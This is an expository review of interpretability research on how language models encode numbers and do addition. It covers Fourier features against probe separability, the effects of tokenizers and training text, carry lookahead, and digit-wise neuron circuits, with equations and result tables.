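People count in tens, round to hundreds and end prices in 99, so a model could learn a period of 10 from its training text. It could also learn a period from a tokenizer that groups digits in threes, which turns long numbers into tokens that run from 000 to 999 and then start again. Zhou and colleagues found periodic features in pretrained embeddings but none in a GPT-2-XL trained on addition from random weights. Those models differed in both training text and task, so the comparison doesn't rule out either explanation.

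In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues concluded that both explanations can be right. A model can learn periodic features from ordinary text, or from addition problems whose numbers span several tokens. Four of the five had also worked on the GPT-2-XL study, and they now think researchers, themselves included, read too much into peaks in a Fourier spectrum.

### A spike is weaker evidence than it looks

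Take the embeddings $e(0),\dots,e(N-1)$ of the single-token numbers, with $N=1000$ for Llama 3's tokenizer. Their Fourier transform at frequency $\nu$ is

$$F_\nu=N^{-1/2}\sum_{n<N}\exp(-2\pi i\,\nu n)\,e(n).$$

A spike at period $T$ is a peak in the power $\lVert F_{1/T}\rVert^2$ above the neighbouring frequencies. A stricter test is whether a linear probe can sort the numbers into mod-$T$ classes, which for $T=10$ means sorting them by last digit. Fu and colleagues trained such probes on nine tenths of the numbers, tested them on the rest, and scored them with Cohen's kappa,

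$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe.

The two tests can disagree because they depend on different things. Let $C_r$ be the class of numbers with remainder $r$, $\mu_r$ the average of their embeddings, and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. Then

$$S_B=\frac1T\sum_{r}(\mu_r-\mu)(\mu_r-\mu)^\top,\qquad S_W=\frac1N\sum_r\sum_{n\in C_r}(e(n)-\mu_r)(e(n)-\mu_r)^\top$$

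describe the spread between the classes and the spread within them. Write $\Phi_T=\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\lVert F_{\ell/T}\rVert^2$ for the total power at the frequencies $1/T,2/T,\dots,(T-1)/T$. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that

$$\operatorname{Tr}(S_B)=\Phi_T/N.$$

(A remark in the main text puts the $N$ on the wrong side.) The power therefore measures how far apart the class averages are, but not how widely each class scatters around its average.

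Theorem 1 of the paper shows that power at period $T$ is necessary for a linear probe to classify $n \bmod T$ above chance, but that no amount of it is sufficient. If $\Phi_T=0$, no linear probe can beat chance. But for any $T\ge2$, any power $C$ and any margin $\varepsilon>0$, there are embeddings with $\Phi_T>C$ on which no linear classifier exceeds an accuracy of $1/T+\varepsilon$.

The first part of the claim is slightly too strong as written. If the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the embeddings 0, −1, 0 and 1, the even and odd numbers' embeddings both average 0, so $\Phi_2=0$. Yet the rule "odd if the embedding is above ½" classifies three of the four numbers correctly. The claim holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe the paper uses, because the best fit gives the embeddings zero weight when the class averages coincide.

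The proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single coordinate:

$$e(n)=A\,(n\bmod T)+B\,\lfloor n/T\rfloor.$$

$A$ sets the distance between the classes, and $B$ spreads out the members of each class. $\Phi_T$ depends only on $A$. With $T=10$, $A=5$ and $B=0.03$, numbers ending in 0 lie between 0 and 2.97, numbers ending in 1 lie between 5 and 7.97, and so on, so a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. If $B$ is 31 instead, the classes overlap so much that the best linear classifier gets only about 11% right, though $\Phi_{10}$ is unchanged.

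A larger $B$ also raises the power at neighbouring frequencies, which complicates this example. At $B=50$ the formula reduces to $e(n)=5n$, a plain number line with no peak at period 10. Setting $B=5$ makes the point better. The peak is then about 100 times as high as its neighbours, but 8, 17, 26 and 35 all have the embedding 40. The thousand numbers share 109 values, and numbers with the same value all have different last digits, so no classifier can identify the last digit of more than 109 of them.

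### What the text supplies

Fu and colleagues found Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models that aren't transformers, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. They also found them without using a model, by taking the Fourier transform of how often each number token occurs in a body of text. Presumably the counts have these spikes because writers favour round numbers.

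To find out what it takes to get separable classes, they trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They kept the network, the tokenizer and the training method fixed and removed one kind of information at a time:

| Change to the training data or to what the model can attend to | κ for last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens in any segment | 77.2 |
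| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 number tokens in any segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number token in any segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | chance |

For the segment rows, the text was unchanged, but attention was blocked across boundaries placed between the numbers. The swap kept every word in place and replaced a document's numbers with a run of numbers taken in order from elsewhere in the corpus. This preserved realistic sequences of numbers but removed their connection to the surrounding words. For the last row, each number was drawn independently, according to how often it occurs overall.

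All ten models had nearly the same spikes. Even the model trained on random numbers had them, so how often each number appears is enough to produce a spike. That might separate round numbers from the rest, but it does little to distinguish numbers that end in 3 from numbers that end in 7.

The model learns something about the last digit from words alone and from number sequences alone, but neither comes close to the full κ of 85.4. κ is 45.0 when each number can interact only with words, and 28.8 when number sequences are kept but their link to the words is broken. Fu and colleagues did not identify which words matter. Prices, dates and page references are plausible candidates, since each favours certain endings.

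They also trained two of these models further on addition with six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model pretrained on intact text learned faster than the one pretrained on random numbers. This fits the idea that separable classes are useful, but the second model had missed everything else that text could teach it about numbers, so the result doesn't show that the classes caused the difference.

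The experiment is convincing evidence that the text matters, but it can't rule out a role for the tokenizer, because all ten models used Llama 3's. That tokenizer splits 2024 into 202|4 and 1985 into 198|5, so many occurrences of the token 202 are pieces of years, unrelated to the quantity 202. The tokenizer determines which pieces of text count as occurrences of a number, so it affects both the frequencies and the associations that the experiment attributes to the text. Separating their effects would require training on the same pages with several tokenizers and, for those that use single digits, probing hidden states instead of embeddings.

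Published models give some indirect evidence. Even with the gaps in GPT-2's vocabulary, a probe for the last digit reaches a κ of 99.9. Three-digit tokens for every number are therefore not necessary for separable classes. The results for other remainders are more surprising:

| Model | κ, mod 10 | κ, mod 3 | κ, mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
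| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

A number's remainder on division by 3 depends on all its digits, so neither a habit of rounding nor the last digit can explain a feature that tracks it. Fu and colleagues note that these remainders become readable in larger or newer models but don't explain why. These models differ in training data as well as size, and a larger model might have been trained on much more arithmetic.

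### The network matters too

Fu and colleagues also varied the network while keeping the text and tokenizer fixed. They compared the transformer with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two recent designs that read text in order and keep a running summary of it. They trained each network with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, which are rules for turning errors into changes of weights. For the last digit, κ ranged from 69.7 to 85.4 across the six combinations. It was higher with Muon than with AdamW in the transformer (85.4 versus 72.1), but lower in Mamba-2 (76.7 versus 80.1).

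These results also show that separable classes can develop without rotary encoding, even though its rotation of vectors might seem to explain why number features lie on circles. Of the three networks, only the transformer uses rotary encoding. The other two have no positional encoding and still develop separable classes.

An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, behaved differently. It had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probes did no better than chance, whether it had four layers or twelve. A bound in the paper shows how that is possible:

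$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\,\lambda_{\max}(S_W)}\;\le\;\lambda_{\max}(S_W^{-1}S_B)\;\le\;\frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)}.$$

The middle term is the largest ratio of between-class to within-class spread along any single direction, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are a matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues. In the LSTM, the within-class spread was 8,569 times as large in its widest direction as in its narrowest. For $T=10$, the upper bound is therefore about 77,000 times the lower bound, so the spectrum alone is almost useless for predicting whether a probe will work. The LSTM's actual ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

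Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, reduced that 8,569 to 1,048. The LSTM's κ rose to 85 for odd and even and to 39 for the last digit. Fu and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. The reason may be that residual connections give the training signal a shorter route from the output back to the embeddings. These probes read only the embeddings, so the original LSTM might have sorted numbers by last digit in a later layer.

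### Addition without any text

Research on circular number codes began with networks trained without text. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 112. The networks first memorised their training examples and much later suddenly began to solve new ones, a pattern known as grokking. They represented the numbers as points on a circle and added by rotation. Zhong and colleagues reported similar circles the same year, as did Gromov. In those experiments, the task itself contained the wraparound. During pretraining on text, Fu and colleagues saw the spikes and the separable classes grow together gradually, without the sudden change seen in grokking.

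Ordinary addition has no wraparound, but a tokenizer can introduce one. Suppose that a tokenizer writes the numbers as aligned three-digit groups, with $a_0$ and $b_0$ the last groups. Each group of the answer is then

$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_0=0$ and the carry $\gamma_{i+1}$ is 1 if $a_i+b_i+\gamma_i\ge1000$ and 0 otherwise. Take 123,456 + 654,789. The last groups give 456 + 789 = 1,245, so the answer's last token is 245 and the carry is 1. The first groups give 123 + 654 + 1 = 778, and the whole answer is 778|245.

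The sum of 456 and 789 is 1,245, and dropping the thousand leaves 245. Because 1,000 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, remainders on division by those numbers stay the same. For example, 6 + 9 = 15, and 245 also ends in 5. The remainder on division by 3 does change, since 456 and 789 are both multiples of 3 but 245 is not. A network that produces tokens like 245 can therefore work out part of each answer from whether the numbers are odd or even, or from their last digits, but remainders on division by 3 help only if it also keeps track of the carry.

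Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights on two versions of addition, with two optimizers and two random seeds for each. In the first, the numbers had one to nine digits. Every model learned to add, had sharp spikes, and gave near-perfect probes for 2, 5 and 10. In the second, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token and no sum wrapped around. The training examples are therefore the same for addition modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111.

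In this second version, each run produced a different spectrum, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one seed grokked the task after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the other never solved new problems. The successful run shows that a network can add single-token numbers without separable classes in its embeddings. This result fits with Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL trained from random weights, which also used a single token for every number.

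A third experiment changed the tokenizer but kept the task, addition with six-digit numbers. The usual spikes and classes appeared with a tokenizer that used three-digit groups, but not with one that made most of the numbers single tokens. This is the most direct evidence that the tokenizer can determine what a model learns about numbers, and it is a training effect in the first section's terms. But the second tokenizer needs close to a million number tokens, compared with a thousand for the first, so the model sees each one far less often. That alone could keep its embeddings disorganised, even without any difference in wraparound.

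### Gaps in the modular explanation

The equation for $c_i$ describes the output, whereas the probes read the input embeddings. Fu and colleagues connect the two through tied embeddings, where one table both represents input tokens and scores output tokens, so pressure on the output acts directly on the input embeddings. All their models use tied embeddings, but many large models keep separate tables, and there the pressure would reach the input embeddings only through the layers between. This dependence on the output agrees with Baeumel and colleagues' experiments, in which the output tokens mattered more than the input tokens.

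The next step in their argument doesn't follow. They claim that predicting $c_i$ pushes $\Phi_{1000}$ up, and that $\Phi_T$ must then be substantial for every $T$ that divides 1,000. But with a thousand numbers and $T=1000$, each class has one member, so $\Phi_{1000}$ is just the total spread of the embeddings. A thousand random vectors would have a large spread and no useful classes. The equation does establish that odd and even, the remainder on division by 5 and the last digit are available as simpler parts of the problem, but the evidence that networks use them comes from experiments.

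The equation also requires the groups to line up from the right. Llama 3's tokenizer, the paper's default, groups digits from the left, so 1,234 + 567 = 1,801 becomes 123|4 + 567 = 180|1, and 180 isn't the sum of any two groups. A weaker version of the argument still holds. The answer's last token is always the sum modulo 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on how many digits the token has, so the answer's last digit is still the sum of the addends' last digits modulo 10.

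To test whether the periods come from base ten, the researchers trained models on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes were perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10 in base 10 and for periods 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, so the periods evidently depend on how the numbers are written. In base 16, however, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance.

Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if two numbers share no divisor other than 1, the remainders for each together determine the remainder for their product. The last digit in base 10 therefore splits into remainders for 2 and 5, and the last digit in base 15 into remainders for 3 and 5. The last digit in base 16 can't be split this way because $16=2^4$, and they conclude that training does not push the network to learn the remainders for smaller factors.

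This doesn't explain why the base-16 model failed to learn odd and even. In base 16, as in base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and the sum of an odd and an even number is odd. The theorem determines when separate remainders are enough to reconstruct a number, but each remainder is well defined without it. The explanation also doesn't fit the base-10 results well. If the tokens hold three digits, the relevant number is $1000=8\times125$, and the theorem splits it into remainders for 8 and 125. It can't split 8 further, just as it can't split 16, yet the base-10 models separated odd from even perfectly. It would help to know whether the base-16 model had learned to add, because probing a model that can't add reveals little about how addition shapes its embeddings.

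### How the order of learning shapes the geometry

Single-token addition can produce a periodic feature under other conditions. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) tracked the embeddings of small networks that started with unusually small random weights and were trained to add two number tokens. Early in training, the embeddings lay along an ordered line. Later, they also split into odd and even numbers, although no sum wrapped around.

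Yao and colleagues explain the line by which answers occur with each number. If the numbers run from 1 to $N$, the number $a$ occurs with the answers $a+1$ to $a+N$, each equally often. Two numbers $a$ and $b$ share $N-|a-b|$ of those answers, so the similarity between their answer distributions is $1-|a-b|/N$, which falls steadily with distance. The odd–even split appears only in statistics that also include the other number in the problem. In the equations for how the embeddings change, each additional context token multiplies a term by another embedding. Terms with more context tokens are therefore tiny while the embeddings are small, so the simplest statistics shape the geometry first.

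In modular addition, every number occurs equally often with every answer, so these counts don't distinguish one number from another. Early in training, the embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. They eventually form a ring, but not in counting order. In one run, neighbours on the ring differed by 19. A different random seed can produce a different geometry from the same data, as Fu and colleagues also saw in single-token addition.

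A small change in the range of numbers can greatly affect how fast a network learns. Yao and colleagues used the numbers from 1 to 20 and varied the modulus. With a modulus of 5, each remainder belongs to exactly four numbers, so the network can't learn anything about one number from the answers without considering the other number in the problem. With a modulus of 6, two remainders belong to four numbers each and the other four belong to three, and this slight imbalance is enough to distinguish numbers without considering the other one. The networks needed thousands of passes through the data for moduli of 4, 5, 10 and 20, which divide 20, and learned much faster with the others.

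They also found that structured embeddings don't guarantee correct answers. A network with attention but no feed-forward step developed clearly structured embeddings on modular addition, yet never learned to solve it.

### Circles from word counts

A more general theory of how text produces such shapes comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They studied months, years and places, starting from how often two words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is that probability for words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the words' own probabilities, then simple word-embedding methods approximately factorise the matrix

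$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

Suppose $M_{ij}$ depends only on the gap between two months, so that March and May are related as October and December are. Each row of the matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. The two strongest eigenvectors place the twelve months on a circle. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning produces an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues measured this regularity in Wikipedia and found the predicted shapes both in word embeddings trained on that text and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

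The circle of months doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. After all information about which months occur together was erased, the months were still in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more at some times of year than others, and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

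Fu and colleagues' one-number segments are a close parallel, because there too no number could interact with another, and the surrounding words still supplied much of the information about last digits. But the theory doesn't carry over to numbers without changes. The association between two years weakens smoothly as the gap between them grows, which makes the slowest waves the strongest and gives no special role to a period of 10. A spike at period 10 requires numbers that are 10, 20 or 30 apart to be associated more than the smooth decline predicts. This is probably true of round numbers, which often appear together in lists. But 20 and 30 surely occur together more often than 23 and 33, so the association depends on which numbers they are as well as on the gap between them, which violates the theory's main assumption.

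The gap between spikes and separable classes can't arise in the same way for the months either, because each month's class has only one member. The numbers up to 999 go through a hundred cycles of ten, so each class has a hundred members, which can lie far apart.

Karkada and colleagues did find tokenizer effects in Gemma 2. Their word embeddings treat a year as one word, but Gemma reads it as four digits. Its hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar, which the researchers attribute to the shared final digits. The strongest pattern in Gemma's hidden states for the US states separated names with two tokens, such as West Virginia and New York, from the rest, and the researchers had to set it aside before the geography became visible.

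## Does digit grouping change how a model does arithmetic?

To answer 347 + 258 = 605, Llama 3 has to choose the token 605 in one pass through its layers. Gemma 2, which writes single digits, only has to choose the 6, and can leave the 0 and the 5 to the next two passes. That sounds easier, but the 6 is the hardest of the three digits:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
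|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 8 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A person adding on paper works down this table, but a model with single-digit tokens writes its answer from the bottom row up. Before it can write the 6, it has to compute whether the tens produce a carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. If 258 were 252, the sum would be 599, and the first digit would be 5.

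The remaining digits are easier. Since 3 + 2 is 5, the 6 means a carry arrived, so the tens must have reached 10 and the next digit is 0. The last digit doesn't depend on a carry. Llama 3 can't use earlier digits this way because it must produce all three at once.

### How far ahead does a single-digit model look?

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one digit ahead when adding. Before writing the hundreds digit, a model checks the sum of the tens digits. It adds no carry if the sum is 8 or less, adds one if the sum is 10 or more, and guesses if the sum is 9.

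They tested this on Mistral 7B and the first Gemma 7B, which use single digits, and on Llama 3 8B. Each model got 100 sums of each of five kinds. The last three columns show how often it wrote the correct hundreds digit:

| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units? | Example | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | no | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 8 or less | yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
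| 9 | no | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| 9 | yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| 10 or more | makes no difference | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The single-digit models had trouble only where the one-digit account predicts it. But they were still right 71 to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they must get some information from the units.

The account also roughly predicts overall accuracy, though partly by luck. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a one-digit lookahead would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. A sum of 9 is the most common and occurs in a tenth of random pairs, so guessing in those cases would give 95% accuracy.

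They also trained probes on the hidden states from which the models produce the hundreds digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes identified the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time. They took this as evidence that the models don't use the units, but low probe accuracy doesn't show that. Writing the 6 in 605 requires only the information that 7 + 8 reaches 10, not that it ends in 5. If that were all a hidden state contained about the units, the best possible probe would identify the units digit of a random sum only 19% of the time. The models' accuracy on the five kinds of sums is much better evidence.

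Llama's advantage does not extend across token boundaries. With six-digit numbers, it has to write the first three digits of the answer before the last three. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the hundreds digits add up to 9, so Llama must account for a carry from the tens to get 223 right. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums like this, but not when the hundreds digits produced a carry on their own. Three-digit tokens therefore seem to move the lookahead problem to the boundary between tokens. The evidence for a one-digit lookahead limit is weaker here, because the test included no sums whose hundreds digits added up to 9 without a carry from the tens. A model that missed some carries might do just as badly.

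### A carry as a quantity

A model could also do better than guessing if it estimated the carry imprecisely. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest that a model tracks how much all the lower digits add up to. They call this amount the carry potential,

$$\Phi=\sum_{j\ge1}\frac{r_j}{10^j},$$

where $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ places to the right. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 347 + 258, $\Phi=0.9+0.15=1.05$, so the carry is 1. For 347 + 252, it is 0.99, so the carry is 0. If the model's estimate of $\Phi$ contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it will make most of its errors when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number.

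They tested this on Qwen3-4B, which tokenizes numbers as single digits, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model got about 86% of the digits right, and its off-by-one errors did cluster around whole-number values of $\Phi$. The formula fitted the error rates fairly well ($R^2=0.80$) with $\sigma\approx0.05$.

At that noise level, a model would miss the carry in 347 + 258 about 16% of the time and add a false one in 347 + 252 about 42% of the time. Averaged over all possible units digits, when the tens digits add up to 9, it would get the hundreds digit right about 76% of the time without a carry from the units and 68% of the time with one. These figures are closer to Mistral's 71% and 77% than the 50% expected from guessing, even though the noise level comes from a different model on a harder task.

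The two accounts lead to different predictions for individual sums. In both 347 + 253 and 347 + 259, the tens digits add up to 9, so the sums should be equally hard under one-digit lookahead. Under the continuous account, the first should be much harder because its $\Phi$ is 1.00, compared with 1.06 for the second. Baeumel and colleagues did not break down their results by units digits, which would help decide between the two accounts.

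Wen and colleagues' probes on Qwen's last layer identified the last digit of the column sum 98.6% of the time and the incoming carry 96.8% of the time. Computing the output digit from the probes' results gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Errors in the carry evidently caused more of the wrong digits, since supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

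They also found that hidden states for the same column sum lie along a path ordered by $\Phi$, and that shifting a hidden state slightly along this path changes the digit when $\Phi$ is near a whole number. This is weaker evidence that the model estimates a continuous quantity, because any model undecided between 5 and 6 will have a last-layer hidden state somewhere between those for 5 and 6, regardless of why it is undecided.

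### Correct digits behind wrong answers

In a single-digit model, much depends on the first digit of the answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B 319,972 sums of three-digit numbers with three-digit answers. It got 3,329 wrong, about 1%, and all but one of those had the wrong hundreds digit. About two-thirds also had the wrong tens digit, while only 16% had the wrong units digit. A missed carry would often produce this pattern. For example, if the model computes 347 + 258 without carrying the 1 from the units, it writes 595 instead of 605.

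Sun and colleagues then selected 800 sums, some of which the model had answered correctly and some incorrectly, and trained probes on 70% of them. The probes read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer, in each of the model's 26 layers. One probe placed the digits around a circle, as Levy and Geva's did, another was a logistic classifier, and a third was a small neural network. In the last few layers, all three identified the hundreds digit that the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. They also identified the correct hundreds digit more than 90% of the time, whether or not the model wrote it. A regression that placed the ten digits along a straight line failed at both tasks.

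The same hidden states can therefore be used to predict mistakes. Several detectors, including some that only checked whether the two probes disagreed, recognised errors with more than 90% accuracy. Some came close to 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The probes don't seem to do the addition themselves. Probes trained to read the digits of the two input numbers at layer 5 were right 88 to 100% of the time, but the correct answer became readable only much later, so access to the inputs evidently isn't enough for a probe to work out the sum. The researchers still don't conclude that the model has a clean copy of the right answer. They think the probes refine partial, noisy information, which fits the idea of an uncertain carry. If a hidden state lies between 5 and 6, even a faint trace of the units could be enough for a trained probe to pick the right digit.

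The model itself has trouble using that information. Detectors trained on plain sums were about 85% accurate at identifying errors in the steps of word problems. But when Sun and colleagues prompted Gemma to redo steps that a detector had flagged, it corrected at most 11.8% of the real errors.

They repeated the probing on Phi-3, whose tokenization they describe as different from Gemma's, and got similar results. But Altıntaş and colleagues list both models as tokenizing each digit separately, so the replication doesn't test digit grouping.

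### Separate neurons for separate digits

Llama 3 has to produce all three digits together, but Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence that it works on the digits separately rather than treating 347 and 258 as whole numbers. They looked for circuits, which are groups of components that together perform one computation, among the neurons of the feed-forward steps. A neuron here is one of the thousands of intermediate values each feed-forward step computes.

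They ran the models on 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions without carries, and grouped the problems by the pair of digits in one column. For the units column, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong to the same group, because both contain 7 + 1. The Fisher score of a neuron compares how much its activity differs between groups with how much it varies within them:

$$F=\frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2}.$$

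Here $n_c$ is the number of problems in group $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity in that group, and $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activity across all groups. The units circuit consists of the neurons whose score for the units column exceeds a threshold, and the other two circuits are defined the same way for their columns.

To test whether a circuit controls its digit, they swapped neuron activity between two problems. For example, a model might run on 123 + 456 = 579 while its hundreds neurons take the values they had on 123 + 562 = 685. If the circuits are independent, the answer should change to 679. The same swap in the tens circuit should give 589, and in the units circuit 575. Over 200 pairs of additions, the answer changed exactly as intended in this share of cases:

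| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models use three-digit tokens, so their input doesn't separate the digits. Yet a swap can change one digit without changing the others, which is good evidence that the models process digits at least partly separately.

However, the circuits are large and imprecise. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in the relevant layers belong to one of them. The results above also use whichever threshold worked best for each circuit. Swapping the units circuit in that model lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. Only 31 points went to the intended answer, while 18 went to other mixtures of the two answers' digits. The remaining 30 went to other outputs, so the swap often disrupted the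 addition instead of redirecting it.

Gemma 2 9B looked different at the equals sign. Its hundreds circuit took up 70 to 90% of the feed-forward neurons in each layer from layer 28 to the end. Its tens circuit was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank, and it had no units circuit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens circuit may work out the carry. Swapping the hundreds circuit reliably changed the hundreds digit, but they call this result somewhat trivial because the swap replaces most of the network's activity.

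The missing units circuit seems to fit the one-digit lookahead, but this method could easily have overlooked such a circuit. The problems contained no carries, so a neuron that activates only when the units digits sum to 10 or more would never have activated and would have had a low Fisher score. Gemma may also have a units circuit that operates later, just before it writes the units digit. The study examined only the position before the first digit, so the comparison shows a difference in which digits the models process at that point, not in how they add a pair of digits.

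A separate test on Llama 3 8B did include carries. Starting from 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12. If those neurons also pass on the carry, the answer should become 582, and otherwise 572. Over 200 such problems, answers without the carry gained far more probability than answers with it, so the units neurons don't seem to send the carry to the tens. For 347 + 258, the digit circuits alone would give 595, and something else has to add the carry to get 605. This test can't rule out that the tens neurons might work out the carry directly from the units digits.

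### Heuristics and pathways

Two other accounts of addition don't mention columns. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Baeumel and colleagues summarize these heuristics as neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 200 and 290 or one that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Many such neurons together push the model towards the right answer.

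These heuristics could be parts of digit circuits. A remainder of 4 on division by 5 means the last digit is 4 or 9, and a range such as 200 to 290 roughly corresponds to a hundreds digit of 2. Baeumel and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each circuit and layer in Llama 3 8B. One in the units circuit responded to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit to results from 900 to 999. But they had chosen these neurons because they tracked one column, so it's unsurprising that the patterns matched it. A better test would start from the neurons that matter most for the answer and count how many track something no single column determines, such as divisibility by 3.

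In the other account, from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Baeumel and colleagues describe it, one pathway estimates the rough size of the result while another works out its last digit. For 47 + 58, a size of about 105 and a last digit of 5 are enough to identify the sum, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5. The Clock algorithm divides the work in much the same way, and neither method needs a separate tens digit or an explicit carry.

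The two-pathway and digit-circuit accounts therefore differ most on the tens circuit, where the evidence is mixed. In both Llama models, swapping the tens circuit worked less often than swapping the other two, which might mean that the tens digit depends partly on an estimate of size. In OLMo 2, swapping the tens circuit worked most often. The carry test is also some evidence against a pure size-and-last-digit method in Llama 3 8B. With a size near 578 and a last digit of 2, that method would give 582, the nearest candidate, but Llama generally favoured the version without the carry. However, the circuits come from sums without carries, where the tens digit depends only on the tens column, so any method may look more digit-wise than it is.

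Estimates of rough size might also explain why the same kind of noise affects the two tokenizations differently, though no experiment has tested this. The carry potential of 1.05 for 347 + 258 is 47 + 58 = 105 divided by 100, so noise of 0.05 is an error of 5 in that sum. A model that writes 605 as one token can correct a small error in size if it also has the last digit. A single-digit model that hasn't yet worked out the last digit can't, so underestimating 105 by 6 removes the carry and changes its first digit from 6 to 5. Both models could therefore use similar estimates and still fail on different problems.

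### Changing only the tokens

Llama 3 and Gemma 2 differ in more than their tokenizers, so comparing them can't show what causes the differences in their circuits. Part of the difference follows from tokenization alone, because a model that writes 605 as one token must determine all three digits by its last layer. It is an open question whether a model that writes one digit per token also works out the later digits in advance.

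The 2026 experiments in which Baeumel and colleagues varied input and output tokens separately address this directly. Their main runs used reversed numbers, so the models never had to foresee a carry, but they also repeated the experiment in normal order. For models that wrote single digits, probes in the last layer at the equals sign identified the later digits this often, where guessing gives about 10%:

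| Input tokens | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, normal order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Three digits | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

When the first digit depends on a carry, the models compute something about the later digits, even though training doesn't reward them for it at that point. The researchers call this a gap between what training rewards and what the task requires, and suggest that it may explain why carries are fragile in larger models. This part of their explanation is plausible and matches the errors of Mistral and Gemma.

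The results fit less well with their broader claim that the input tokens hardly matter compared with the output tokens. Both rows of the table describe models that write single digits, yet the later digits are much easier for probes to read when the input numbers are whole tokens. One possible explanation, which probes alone can't confirm, is that a model that receives 347 and 258 as whole tokens can more easily estimate the whole sum and take the first digit from that, while a model that receives separate digits computes little more than the carry.

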